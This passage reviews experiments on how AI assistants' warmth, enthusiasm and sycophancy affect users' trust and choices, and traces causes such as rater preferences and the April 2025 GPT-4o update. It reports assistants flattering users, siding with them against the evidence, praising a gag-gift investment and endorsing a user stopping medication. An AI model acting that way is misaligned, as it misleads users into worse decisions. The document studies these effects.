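Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) controlled the content much more tightly in *Personalized to Persuade*. They told 407 people in Britain about Harborview, a fictional city considering a flood barrier. Experts had recommended a budget to cover the project's risks, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then asked questions of an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, participants gave their decision and confidence rating again.

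The researchers wrote the assistant's arguments in advance and used the same ones for everybody. The warm version opened each answer with a greeting that praised the question, such as "Great question", and added emojis. Separately, for half the participants, the assistant explained its arguments with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. The table shows how far confidence in the experts fell, on average, in each group.

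| | Neutral assistant | Warm assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments not tailored | 11.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Arguments tailored to the person | 4.4 points | 8.2 points |

The plainest assistant was the most persuasive. Without tailoring, warmth reduced the assistant's persuasive effect by 7.7 points after adjustment for participants' characteristics (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3). With tailoring, warmth seemed to increase the effect by about 4 points, but that difference was not significant. Averaged over both halves of the experiment, warmth made almost no difference. It would take a replication to tell whether warmth works differently depending on whether it is combined with tailoring, or whether the group that got the plainest assistant happened to be easy to persuade.

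Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have made people suspect the assistant was trying to persuade them, and that emojis may have made it look less competent. They tested neither explanation. Warm and neutral answers were equally long (about 98 words without tailoring and 119 with it), but the warm ones were easier to read. After they adjusted for readability, the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant.

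The researchers' "warmth" is closer to a mixture of praise and cheerfulness, since "Great question" expresses little care for the person. They also combined warmth with enthusiasm in their measure, averaging participants' ratings of how warm, friendly, kind and enthusiastic the answers were. The experiment is therefore arguably more relevant to enthusiasm than the paper's title suggests.

But the cheerfulness was about the question. A reader who treats an adviser's emotion as evidence learns nothing about a flood budget from "Great question", but could learn something from "Oh, a café!!" because it is a reaction to the user's plan. The experiment therefore tests decorative cheerfulness reasonably well, but it is a poor test of excitement about something the user wants to do.

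### When trust and choices come apart

Asking people whether they liked an assistant is much easier than finding out whether it changed what they did, but it is a bad substitute. In the flood experiment, the warm greetings had no detectable effect on trust or votes. Without tailoring, 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking with the neutral assistant, and 58% did so after talking with the warm one; only their confidence in the experts differed.

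*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) found a difference in trust that didn't lead to more giving. Each of the 360 participants spent three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that was raising money for a fictional wildlife charity, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. The chatbots were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional, in all eight combinations.

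People rated the optimistic chatbots 0.22 points more trustworthy and 0.37 points more competent, and felt better after talking with them. Yet they donated slightly more to the pessimistic ones, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Donations did not differ significantly across the eight chatbots.

Individuals who rated the chatbot higher also donated more, by €0.97 for each extra point of trust and €0.92 for each extra point of perceived competence. If those relationships were causal, the optimistic chatbots' higher ratings should have raised donations by about €0.55 per person, but donations were, if anything, lower. Perhaps people who were already inclined to give also rated the chatbot more favorably, in which case making a chatbot more likeable won't raise more money.

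The experiment changed more than tone, however. The researchers instructed the pessimistic chatbots never to mention hope and to focus on loss and death, while the optimistic ones told success stories. The chatbots therefore made different claims, using data and anecdotes they had made up. Pessimism also has different implications in different settings. A gloomy fundraiser implies that the animals need more help, which is a reason to give, while a gloomy business adviser implies that the café will fail, which is a reason to keep the job. So even if pessimism raises donations, an assistant's flat reply could put someone off a plan.

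Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found the reverse, that choices changed but trust did not. They asked 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market to rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments. The participants then talked with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance, and ranked the companies again. For half of them, the model matched its style to their answers on a personality questionnaire. For the other half, it used plain statements and a flat tone. Independently of style, half the participants got arguments tied to their own circumstances and values, such as their job, age or income.

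| | Flat style | Matched style | Arguments not tailored | Tailored arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement toward the AI's ranking (4 is the maximum) | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Likeability of the AI (1 to 5) | 4.08 | 4.11 | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Trust in the AI's performance (0 to 7) | 5.32 | 5.33 | 5.25 | 5.41 |

Tailored arguments moved people toward the AI's ranking. People who got these arguments felt more influenced by the AI than the others did, but they didn't like or trust it more. Matched style didn't change people's opinion of the AI or how close they ended up to its ranking.

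The 12.5-point difference in how many people changed their ranking is less clear. It was significant by itself (p = 0.044) but not after the researchers corrected for testing eight outcomes, so it could just as well be noise. The extra changes also didn't bring people any closer to the AI's ranking on average. If the difference is real, a livelier conversation might prompt people to reconsider without moving them toward the AI's view.

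This is weaker evidence about enthusiasm than it first seems. Rahman and colleagues told the model to use exclamation marks, emojis and interjections with highly extraverted people, and other styles with everyone else. Averaging over all participants could hide an effect of excitement on the people who got it. The styles also differed in hedging and reply length, so the adviser sounded more confident to some participants than to others. The experiment did have a good check on content. A second language model read the conversations without labels showing which version each came from, and judged that both versions used about the same amount of company evidence.

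In an undergraduate thesis, *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, Oleksa (2026) gave 108 people advice on four moral dilemmas from a neutral chatbot, a caring one, or one that treated the dilemma as a shared problem. People followed all three about equally, but they also saw no meaningful difference between the chatbots' manners, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of manner. In an exploratory analysis, people who had been unsure of their first answer moved further toward the caring chatbot's advice than toward the neutral one's. This is weak evidence, but it suggests looking separately at people who haven't made up their minds.

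### How large an effect these studies could have missed

An experiment at the University of Bayreuth gives a sense of scale because it measured the effect of a chatbot openly arguing for something. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds that followed the same invented share index. The first fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the second charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 100 units at a time, the first keeps 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units of each purchase and the second keeps 94 × 0.97 = 91.2, before any change in the index, so the second is better whatever the market does. Below 67 units per purchase, the first is better.

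With real money at stake, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund without advice. A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini then argued for a fund the researchers had picked at random. When it argued for the better fund, 87.2% chose correctly, and when it argued for the worse one, only 34.4% did. Human advisers without professional experience, who earned a commission for success, moved people less (to 80.1% and 48.8%). Telling investors that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no detectable difference.

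Greubel and colleagues didn't separate the influence of the chatbot's tone from that of its recommendation, its arguments and anything else in its messages, but it would be surprising if tone alone had as much influence as all of them together. If it had a fifth as much, it would have moved 5 people in 100. An effect of that size would matter for a product with a billion users, but the experiments on tone would probably have missed it.

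To have an 80% chance of detecting a given difference between two groups, when about half the people would choose either option, an experiment needs roughly this many people:

| True difference in choices | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 25 percentage points | 63 |
| 10 percentage points | 390 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,570 |
| 2 percentage points | 9,800 |

The travel experiment had about 90 people per group. In the flood experiment, the two untailored groups included 141 people who had first approved the budget. Their votes are compatible with warmth changing the share who switched by anywhere from a 19 percentage point decrease to a 13 point increase. These experiments make it unlikely that cheerfulness persuades people as much as a good argument does, but they can't distinguish a modest effect from none.

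These experiments share another limitation that more participants wouldn't fix. Each assistant kept roughly the same manner throughout, whatever the participant proposed. The concierge, for example, would have sounded delighted by any trip. Because each participant met only one assistant, they had no other tone to compare with and no reason to think that its excitement depended on what they had said. If enthusiasm works as advice mainly when it differs from what a user is used to, these experiments left out the condition in which it should matter most.

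### What a decisive experiment would look like

The fund task would be a good starting point, because it has a right answer that many people miss. Participants would first make a provisional choice, and the assistant would then react to that choice without recommending anything. Suppose someone picks the fund called Bellerophon over the one called TurquoiseLake. An excited reply could be:

> Oh, Bellerophon!! It takes 6 units from each purchase and 3% at the end. TurquoiseLake takes 2 units and 9%. Which one costs less depends on how much you invest. You can still switch!

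An even reply would open with "Thanks, I've noted Bellerophon" and drop the exclamation marks. A flat one would start with the fees. The researchers would write the replies themselves, because a model asked to sound enthusiastic may also add praise, predictions or confidence. Separate readers would then list every claim in each reply, and the lists should match. The replies would contain no persona or emojis, though researchers could test emojis in a separate group.

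The experiment needs all three tones because, with only the excited and flat versions, a difference could mean either that excitement encourages people or that flatness discourages them, and a developer would respond differently to each. Tone would also have to be assigned at random, so that people with the worse fund got the excited reply about as often as people with the better one. The main result would be how many people with the worse fund stay with it after each reply.

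An experiment could test the effect of the assistant's baseline tone by having each participant first make a few practice choices. The assistant would sound excited about every choice for half the participants, and about only some choices for the other half. If people use tone as evidence, a later flat reply should discourage the first group more, and a later excited reply should encourage the second group more.

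A further group would be told beforehand that the computer picks the assistant's tone at random. This is the same method as telling students that a room makes them tense. People who infer something from the assistant's excitement should stop doing so once they know where it comes from. If the effect persists, a change in mood is a more likely explanation, though people may also fail to ignore a tone that they know carries no information.

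Participants should make their choice before answering any questions about trust or liking, because those questions could draw attention to the tone. It would also help to offer a free fee calculator and record who opens it, because an excited reply might make people less likely to check even if it leaves most choices unchanged. Less checking would do harm on a harder problem.

Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 4,700 people across the three tones. This is realistic, since Greubel and colleagues recruited 4,198. Their participants earned £4.46 on average, so paying 4,700 people at that rate would come to about £21,000. Looking only at people who start with the worse fund would take nearly three times as many participants, because only about 36% of people choose it without advice. The researchers could reduce that number by making the fees harder to compare, so that more people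 start with the worse fund. They should also announce in advance how small an effect would be too small to matter. With 1,570 people per tone, a result of exactly zero would rule out effects larger than about 3.5 points in either direction.

Even this experiment would use a fund that people had picked a minute earlier and had no reason to be attached to. Someone who has wanted to open a café for ten years might ignore the assistant's tone completely or be desperate for any sign of approval. To find out, researchers would need a second study that used people's own plans and varied the tone at random while keeping the facts and assessment fixed. Months later, they would ask who had quit their job, signed a contract or given up the plan. Participants would have to agree to this in advance, which might make them more alert to tone than ordinary users are.

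## Experiments that change praise and agreement together

Experiments on sycophancy have found larger effects than the experiments on tone, but they also change more of the reply. The sycophantic assistant usually agrees with the user, praises her and picks arguments for her side, all at once. Two of the most careful studies seem to contradict each other. In one, people who talked with a sycophantic assistant became more certain that they had been right. In the other, an assistant that favoured whatever people were leaning towards moved them, on average, away from it.

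### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people. *Science* published a later version in March 2026, which had over 2,400 participants according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. The figures below come from the October 2025 preprint, which had 1,604 participants.

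The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. Another model labelled whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or wanted to do. Among replies that took a side, the human advisers endorsed the user 39% of the time. The models' average was 47 percentage points higher, or about 86%.

The models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. The preprint's chart shows this gap in percentage points, subtracting the human rate from each model's rate. Scientific American reports that models were 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user, which is easy to misread. Taken literally, that would put the models' rate at about 58% (the human rate of 39% × 1.49). The preprint's abstract has the same problem.

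However, the 86% counts only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's actions, which for a typical model were 885 of 3,027. The rest were neutral or endorsed the actions only by implication. Cheng and colleagues tried several other ways of counting, and the models still endorsed users' actions far more often than people did.

They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the top-voted comment said the poster had. The models found the poster not at fault in 51% of these cases. In one example, described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top comment said visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park. For the 51% figure, though, the researchers allowed the models only a verdict of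 a few letters, so a cheerful tone can't explain any of it.

Maier and colleagues object that Reddit users are unusually argumentative, which would exaggerate the gap between how often AI and humans affirm people. But in their own donation experiment, where ordinary people gave advice in live chats, the AI's affirmation rate was still 40 points higher than the human advisers'. They counted implicit endorsements too, so the two gaps aren't quite comparable. Even so, argumentative Reddit users seem unlikely to explain most of the difference.

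### What one conversation did

Cheng and colleagues then tested how this affirmation affects people. In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as the poster in one of four Reddit disputes where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Some read a GPT-4o reply that supported their side, and others read a reply in a similar style that said they were in the wrong.

In the second experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on scales from 1 to 7, when the assistant took their side.

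| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they thought they were | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People also rated the affirming assistant's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. People described the affirming and critical assistants as objective or fair about equally often, so users of the affirming one don't seem to have noticed that it was taking sides.

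An exploratory analysis of the replies suggests one way this could have happened. The affirming assistant mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view. Similarly, a reply about a café could leave out the competitor across the street. That omission could mislead the user even if every sentence in the reply were true and calmly worded.

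### A result that most experts got wrong

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30. For example, participants decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or how many boring counting jobs to take on for pay. They first said which way they were leaning. They then either made the final decision right away or first chatted for about three minutes with an assistant. This was either an ordinary assistant (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2) or a version with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Every participant experienced all three conditions, on different decisions.

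The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised were supportive. In all 30 tasks, it flattered participants more than it criticised them.

If people simply absorbed this, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Without a chat, their final choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. A chat with the ordinary assistant reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though many of the individual estimates were too noisy to be strong evidence on their own. In the only task with even marginal evidence of a wider gap, people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee.

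The more sycophantic version raised the share of supportive arguments to 77%, and most of the narrowing disappeared. But it didn't push people further apart than no chat did. The estimate was still a narrowing of 0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from a narrowing of about 0.10 to a widening of about 0.04).

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict what would happen. 85% expected the assistant to be sycophantic. When asked to assume that it was, 82% predicted that chatting would move people's choices further apart. Only six researchers predicted both that the ordinary assistant would bring choices closer together and that sycophancy would work against this.

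### How information can outweigh flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the assistant told people useful things they hadn't considered, and that this mattered more than its bias. In one of their transcripts, a participant leans towards taking on more counting jobs. The assistant agrees that this could increase earnings if the participant can stay focused, then warns that repetitive work feels longer once you're doing it. By the researchers' measure, a reply with one argument on each side isn't sycophantic. But even a lopsided reply can contain an objection the person had missed, and that objection may matter more than three reasons they already knew.

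A bit of validation could also help by making people more willing to listen to an objection. It could help, too, that people may have learned to discount an assistant's compliments, as they do advertisements.

The accuracy results support this account. In tasks with a right answer, chatting with the ordinary assistant reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Extra time to think is a less convincing explanation, because people also spent time chatting with the more sycophantic version, and it barely narrowed the difference. People also don't seem to have noticed the flattery and reacted against it, since more flattery should then have narrowed the difference further.

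Their argument is weaker for tasks without a right answer. People also became surer of their choices in these tasks, by 0.12 standard deviations, and Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that people had learned something. But the more sycophantic assistant increased certainty more and apparently reduced errors less where errors could be measured, so greater certainty is poor evidence of better decisions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of an assistant, from objective to very sycophantic, and found that people's confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions. Perhaps people grow more confident in a view just by discussing it.

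An ordinary assistant also seems to do harm in at least one set task. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people try to discover a hidden rule about sequences of numbers. They tend to test only examples that fit their first guess, so they never find out that it's wrong. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave a version of the puzzle to 557 people and found that an ordinary GPT model made them less likely to discover the rule and raised their confidence. This is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation, because an assistant that supplies only examples that fit people's guesses gives them no new information about whether they're wrong.

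*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found a similar result with novices solving problems. More of their wrong beliefs became neutral or correct with a less sycophantic chatbot than with a more sycophantic one.

### Why the two studies disagree

Cheng and colleagues' live experiment differs from Conlon and Schwardmann's in several ways that matter for someone with a plan.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
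|---|---|---|
| Topic | A conflict from the person's own life | Ten set tasks |
| Comparison | An assistant that treated the person as being in the wrong | No conversation |
| Outcome | Ratings and stated intentions | Final choices, with money at stake in 24 of the 30 tasks |
| Starting view | An opinion about something they had really done | A leaning formed minutes earlier |

The comparison group probably accounts for much of the disagreement. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people rated how right they had been at roughly 4.2 out of 7 after talking with the critical assistant and 5.2 after talking with the affirming one. Nobody knows how they would have rated themselves without a conversation. The affirming assistant may have raised their ratings from 4.2, or the critical one may have lowered them from 5.2. A starting point of 5.2 is plausible because these people were remembering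 their own side of a quarrel.

Sycophancy pushed people in the same direction in both studies. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic assistant left people about 0.09 standard deviations closer to their initial leaning than the ordinary one. Judging from the width of their confidence intervals, Cheng and colleagues found effects of roughly 0.6 standard deviations on people's belief that they were in the right and a quarter of a standard deviation on their willingness to make amends. Those effects are bigger, but they come from comparing an assistant that took the user's side with one that went against her, a much bigger change than adding a sentence to an ordinary assistant's instructions.

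The experiments also measured different outcomes. Saying that you would apologise doesn't commit you to anything, and people may say it less readily just after an assistant has told them they did nothing wrong, then apologise the next morning anyway. Maier and colleagues measured donations of real money and found that advice made no significant difference. Their data suggest a reason. When they asked the model directly how to split the £97, it gave the whole sum to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Its advice would therefore have left people with about £60 more than its direct answer. If it mostly suggested what they already had in mind, it's not surprising that donations hardly changed.

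The woman with the café plan is much closer to Cheng and colleagues' participants in how she relates to the question. The plan is hers, she wants it to be good, and the assistant hears only her side. In the other experiment, a participant who leans towards sending a stranger $2 has little to lose by changing their mind.

She may also have less to learn from an ordinary assistant. Someone who has thought about a café for ten years has probably heard the common objections and found answers she likes. Conlon and Schwardmann found more narrowing among people who had initially misunderstood a task (0.36 standard deviations, against 0.19 for the others), though the difference wasn't significant. But if she has never run a business, an assistant could tell her a lot about factual matters such as break-even points and leases. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison with no chat is the more useful one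 for her, since the realistic alternative to asking an assistant is often to ask nobody.

PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments on issues about which people have strong opinions, such as gun control. Participants discussed these issues with a chatbot that validated their views, one that questioned them, or one without special instructions, while a control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Conlon and Schwardmann, discussing what appears to be the same work, report that ordinary models had no effect on attitudes, and that the specially instructed ones sometimes did. Political views differ from business plans, but this suggests that the helpful effect of an ordinary assistant may fade when people care about the answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also say that sycophancy may do more harm where someone's identity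 or ego is involved.

### Whether people want more of it

The studies also seem to disagree about what users like, and again most of the difference comes from what the sycophantic assistant was compared with. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. People dislike an assistant that tells them they behaved badly, but they may already get about as much validation from ordinary assistants as they want.

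In *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean account, Lee (2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem of their own with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular chatbot with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages. The ordinary chatbot had nearly the same effects as the validating one.

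So an ordinary assistant may already be close to the sycophantic end on personal problems. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models on the opening messages from their tasks, and all of them raised more supporting than opposing arguments, with no clear trend since 2024. If assistants behave similarly when someone describes a plan, a user who wants to be challenged will have to ask.

Some harms may also take longer than a single conversation to appear. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people, one of them over three weeks, and their main finding is the paper's title, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. If the effect applies to advice, a user used to an agreeable assistant might find it more tiring to hear a friend's doubts about her café, and stop asking for the friend's opinion.

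### How much of this is due to tone

People responded to flattery from computers long before language models existed. In 1997, B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer. One group got praise they believed was based on their performance, another got similar praise after learning that it was unrelated to their performance, and a third got neutral feedback. Both kinds of praise put people in a better mood than neutral feedback did and made them think more highly of the computer and of their own performance, with little difference between the two kinds.

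This is a small study, and nobody in it had to decide anything important. Still, it weakens the assumption that users will be safe once they know an assistant flatters everybody. Fogg and Nass varied praise, though, so their result isn't evidence about exclamation marks.

The newer studies suggest that tone plays a fairly small role. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy. The two kinds differed by 2.17 standard deviations on uncritical agreement, 1.85 on obsequiousness and only 0.46 on excitement. If the assistants in other sycophancy experiments differed in a similar way, excitement would need to have a very strong effect to explain much of their influence on people.

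Conlon and Schwardmann compared the parts of sycophancy more directly, using ratings of thousands of conversations. The share of supportive arguments best predicted how an assistant affected choices, and flattery predicted it least. These are only correlations, and flattery may be harder to rate accurately than a list of arguments, which would make it look less important than it is. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people mainly follow compliments.

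Sun and Wang (2026) varied agreement and flattery separately in a study on self-driving cars. Conlon and Schwardmann report that agreement without flattery raised trust in the assistant but hardly changed attitudes to the cars. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, people often recognise excessive flattery, but an assistant that adopts their opinion in a neutral tone can seem more authentic. A developer who removed the flattery but left the agreement might therefore make the sycophancy harder to notice.

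The best evidence on tone in these experiments comes from Cheng and colleagues' first one. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to sound like a close friend, with phrases like "Hey there", while keeping its content the same. The friendly style had no detectable effect on how right people thought they were or on their willingness to make amends. The reply's verdict moved people's ratings of how right they were by two points on a seven-point scale. If the comparison of styles was about as precise as the comparison of verdicts, it could have missed an effect of a few tenths of a point.

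So it is reasonable to attribute most of the effect on judgement to the verdict and the arguments, and at most a small part to friendliness. These experiments are weaker evidence about enthusiasm, because the friendly replies were mainly warm towards the person, and no experiment made the assistant sound more enthusiastic about a plan without changing its verdict.

Tone and content are also hard to separate in a real product. The extra instruction in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was about how the user should feel, not about leaving out objections, but it still raised the share of supportive arguments from 62% to 77%. An instruction to be upbeat about users' plans could plausibly do the same, and so lead to worse decisions even if the tone itself were harmless.

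Friendliness did affect trust in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, but the effect depended on the assistant's verdict. When the assistant told people they were in the wrong, a friendly style raised their trust in its morals and integrity by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7. When it told them they were in the right, friendliness did not raise trust, and the estimated effect was slightly negative. A kind tone may therefore help an assistant more when it has bad news about a user's café plan than when it likes the plan.

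## What makes an assistant sound enthusiastic

An assistant's enthusiasm can come from its training text, its raters' preferences, its system prompt or the user's own excitement. Most research on these causes measures agreement or warmth, not enthusiasm, so it better explains why assistants side with users than why they sound enthusiastic.

### Human text and the user's hints

People who write to an excited friend usually sound excited too. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, will therefore probably continue in the same mood when it reads "I'm finally opening my café!" It may also adopt the writer's opinion. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from base models to finished assistants. It measured how much putting a sentence such as "I think the answer is B"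 before a multiple-choice question raised the probability of B. Every base model moved towards the suggested answer, and moved further if the suggestion came from a professor than if it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. Much of this was probably the models repeating a letter they had just read, since a sentence that merely mentioned B had at least half as much effect as the professor's suggestion.

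Models seem to learn to give way to objections in later training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, while all the later versions gave them up more often. The change appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, and before any preference training. In one family of models, preference training then reduced it. Raters' preferences therefore can't fully explain sycophancy. However, the test can't measure tone, because the model answers with a single letter.

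Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied a situation closer to the café plan, in which people ask for feedback on a piece of work. They asked five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again with a hint such as "I really like the poem" or "I wrote the poem". GPT-4, acting as judge, often rated the feedback more positive with these hints, and rated it more negative when the user said they disliked the text, although the text was the same. "I've dreamed of this café for ten years" is the same kind of hint, though the study's measure mixes tone, praise and stated assessment, and the models are long out of date.

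An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may agree too readily because of what it knows about the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a message from an invented user, with or without a paragraph describing that user. The description made every model more likely to agree when it should have objected, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the models were apparently responding to the match between the person and the message.

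### What raters reward

Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause in a public set of human preferences that Anthropic collected. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but raters also favored truthfulness. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

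A preference this weak can still have a large effect. Suppose that raters choose the more excited of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time, and that the assistant initially opens 20% of its replies with excitement. In the standard mathematical model of preference training, the developer rewards preferred replies and penalises departures from the original model. The odds of an excited opening then end up at

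$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds go up about 7.4-fold, and the assistant opens 65% of its replies with excitement. (The numbers are invented, and real training usually stops short of this limit.)

Whether raters have such a preference depends on who they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took replies from three human preference datasets and scored them on a scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating the user's claims.

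| Preference data | Preferred reply validated more | Equal | Preferred reply validated less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers playing the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (real users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The gap in favour of validation was about 11 points in the first set, 9 in the second and almost nothing in the third. Raters seem to have some sense of when validation is deserved. For valid claims about the user's own actions and work, the category closest to a plan, the gaps were 15, 12 and 3 points. For claims of this kind that nobody could verify, they were 9, 8 and −2, which counts against the idea that people reward any flattery. But when users of Chatbot Arena made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23 points, compared with −2 in Community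 Alignment. People may be more indulgent when their own opinion is under discussion.

When the rater is another model, its written instructions matter too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write such instructions for values that sound harmless, without mentioning sycophancy. Its instructions for "supportiveness" rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on instructions for each of 20 values and for each value's opposite. Models trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with neutral instructions. Supportiveness made the most difference, at 6 points.

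These effects are small, and the researchers chose the values because they were likely to produce them. When they picked 20 values at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it. Still, a company could plausibly ask its AI rater to favor supportive replies and not notice that the rater was counting agreement as support.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of an assistant becoming too enthusiastic began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Within days, users were complaining about its enthusiasm, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*. In one widely shared post, a Reddit user had asked ChatGPT about selling literal "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. According to VentureBeat, ChatGPT called the idea genius and "viral gold", and suggested investing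 $30,000 in it.

Playing along with a joke is reasonable, so this post alone shows little about how the model treated serious plans. Recommending a $30,000 investment, though, goes well beyond that. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* mentions a more worrying report, in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for replies like those ChatGPT users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI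 didn't describe testing the changes by removing them one at a time, so it's unclear how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a plausible cause of an assistant's enthusiasm. Paid raters usually judge replies to someone else, or to a person they are pretending to be, while users judge replies to themselves. If the assistant praises a user's café, she rates that reply long before she knows whether the café will make money.

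OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model generally did well on standard tests of its behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and some were uneasy about its changed tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called that decision wrong.

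By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update changed tone, praise and agreement together, so nobody can tell from this episode what effect tone had alone. But the testers noticed the tone before the company had measured the agreement. If tone and agreement tend to change together, an unexplained rise in enthusiasm is a reason to check a model's judgement before releasing it.

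### Emotion vectors

Anthropic found evidence inside a model that the two do change together. While a language model reads and writes, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its internal state. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how these numbers encode emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a particular emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal state over the stories and subtracted the average over all emotions:

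$$v_{\text{happy}} = \bar{a}_{\text{happy}} - \bar{a}_{\text{all emotions}}$$

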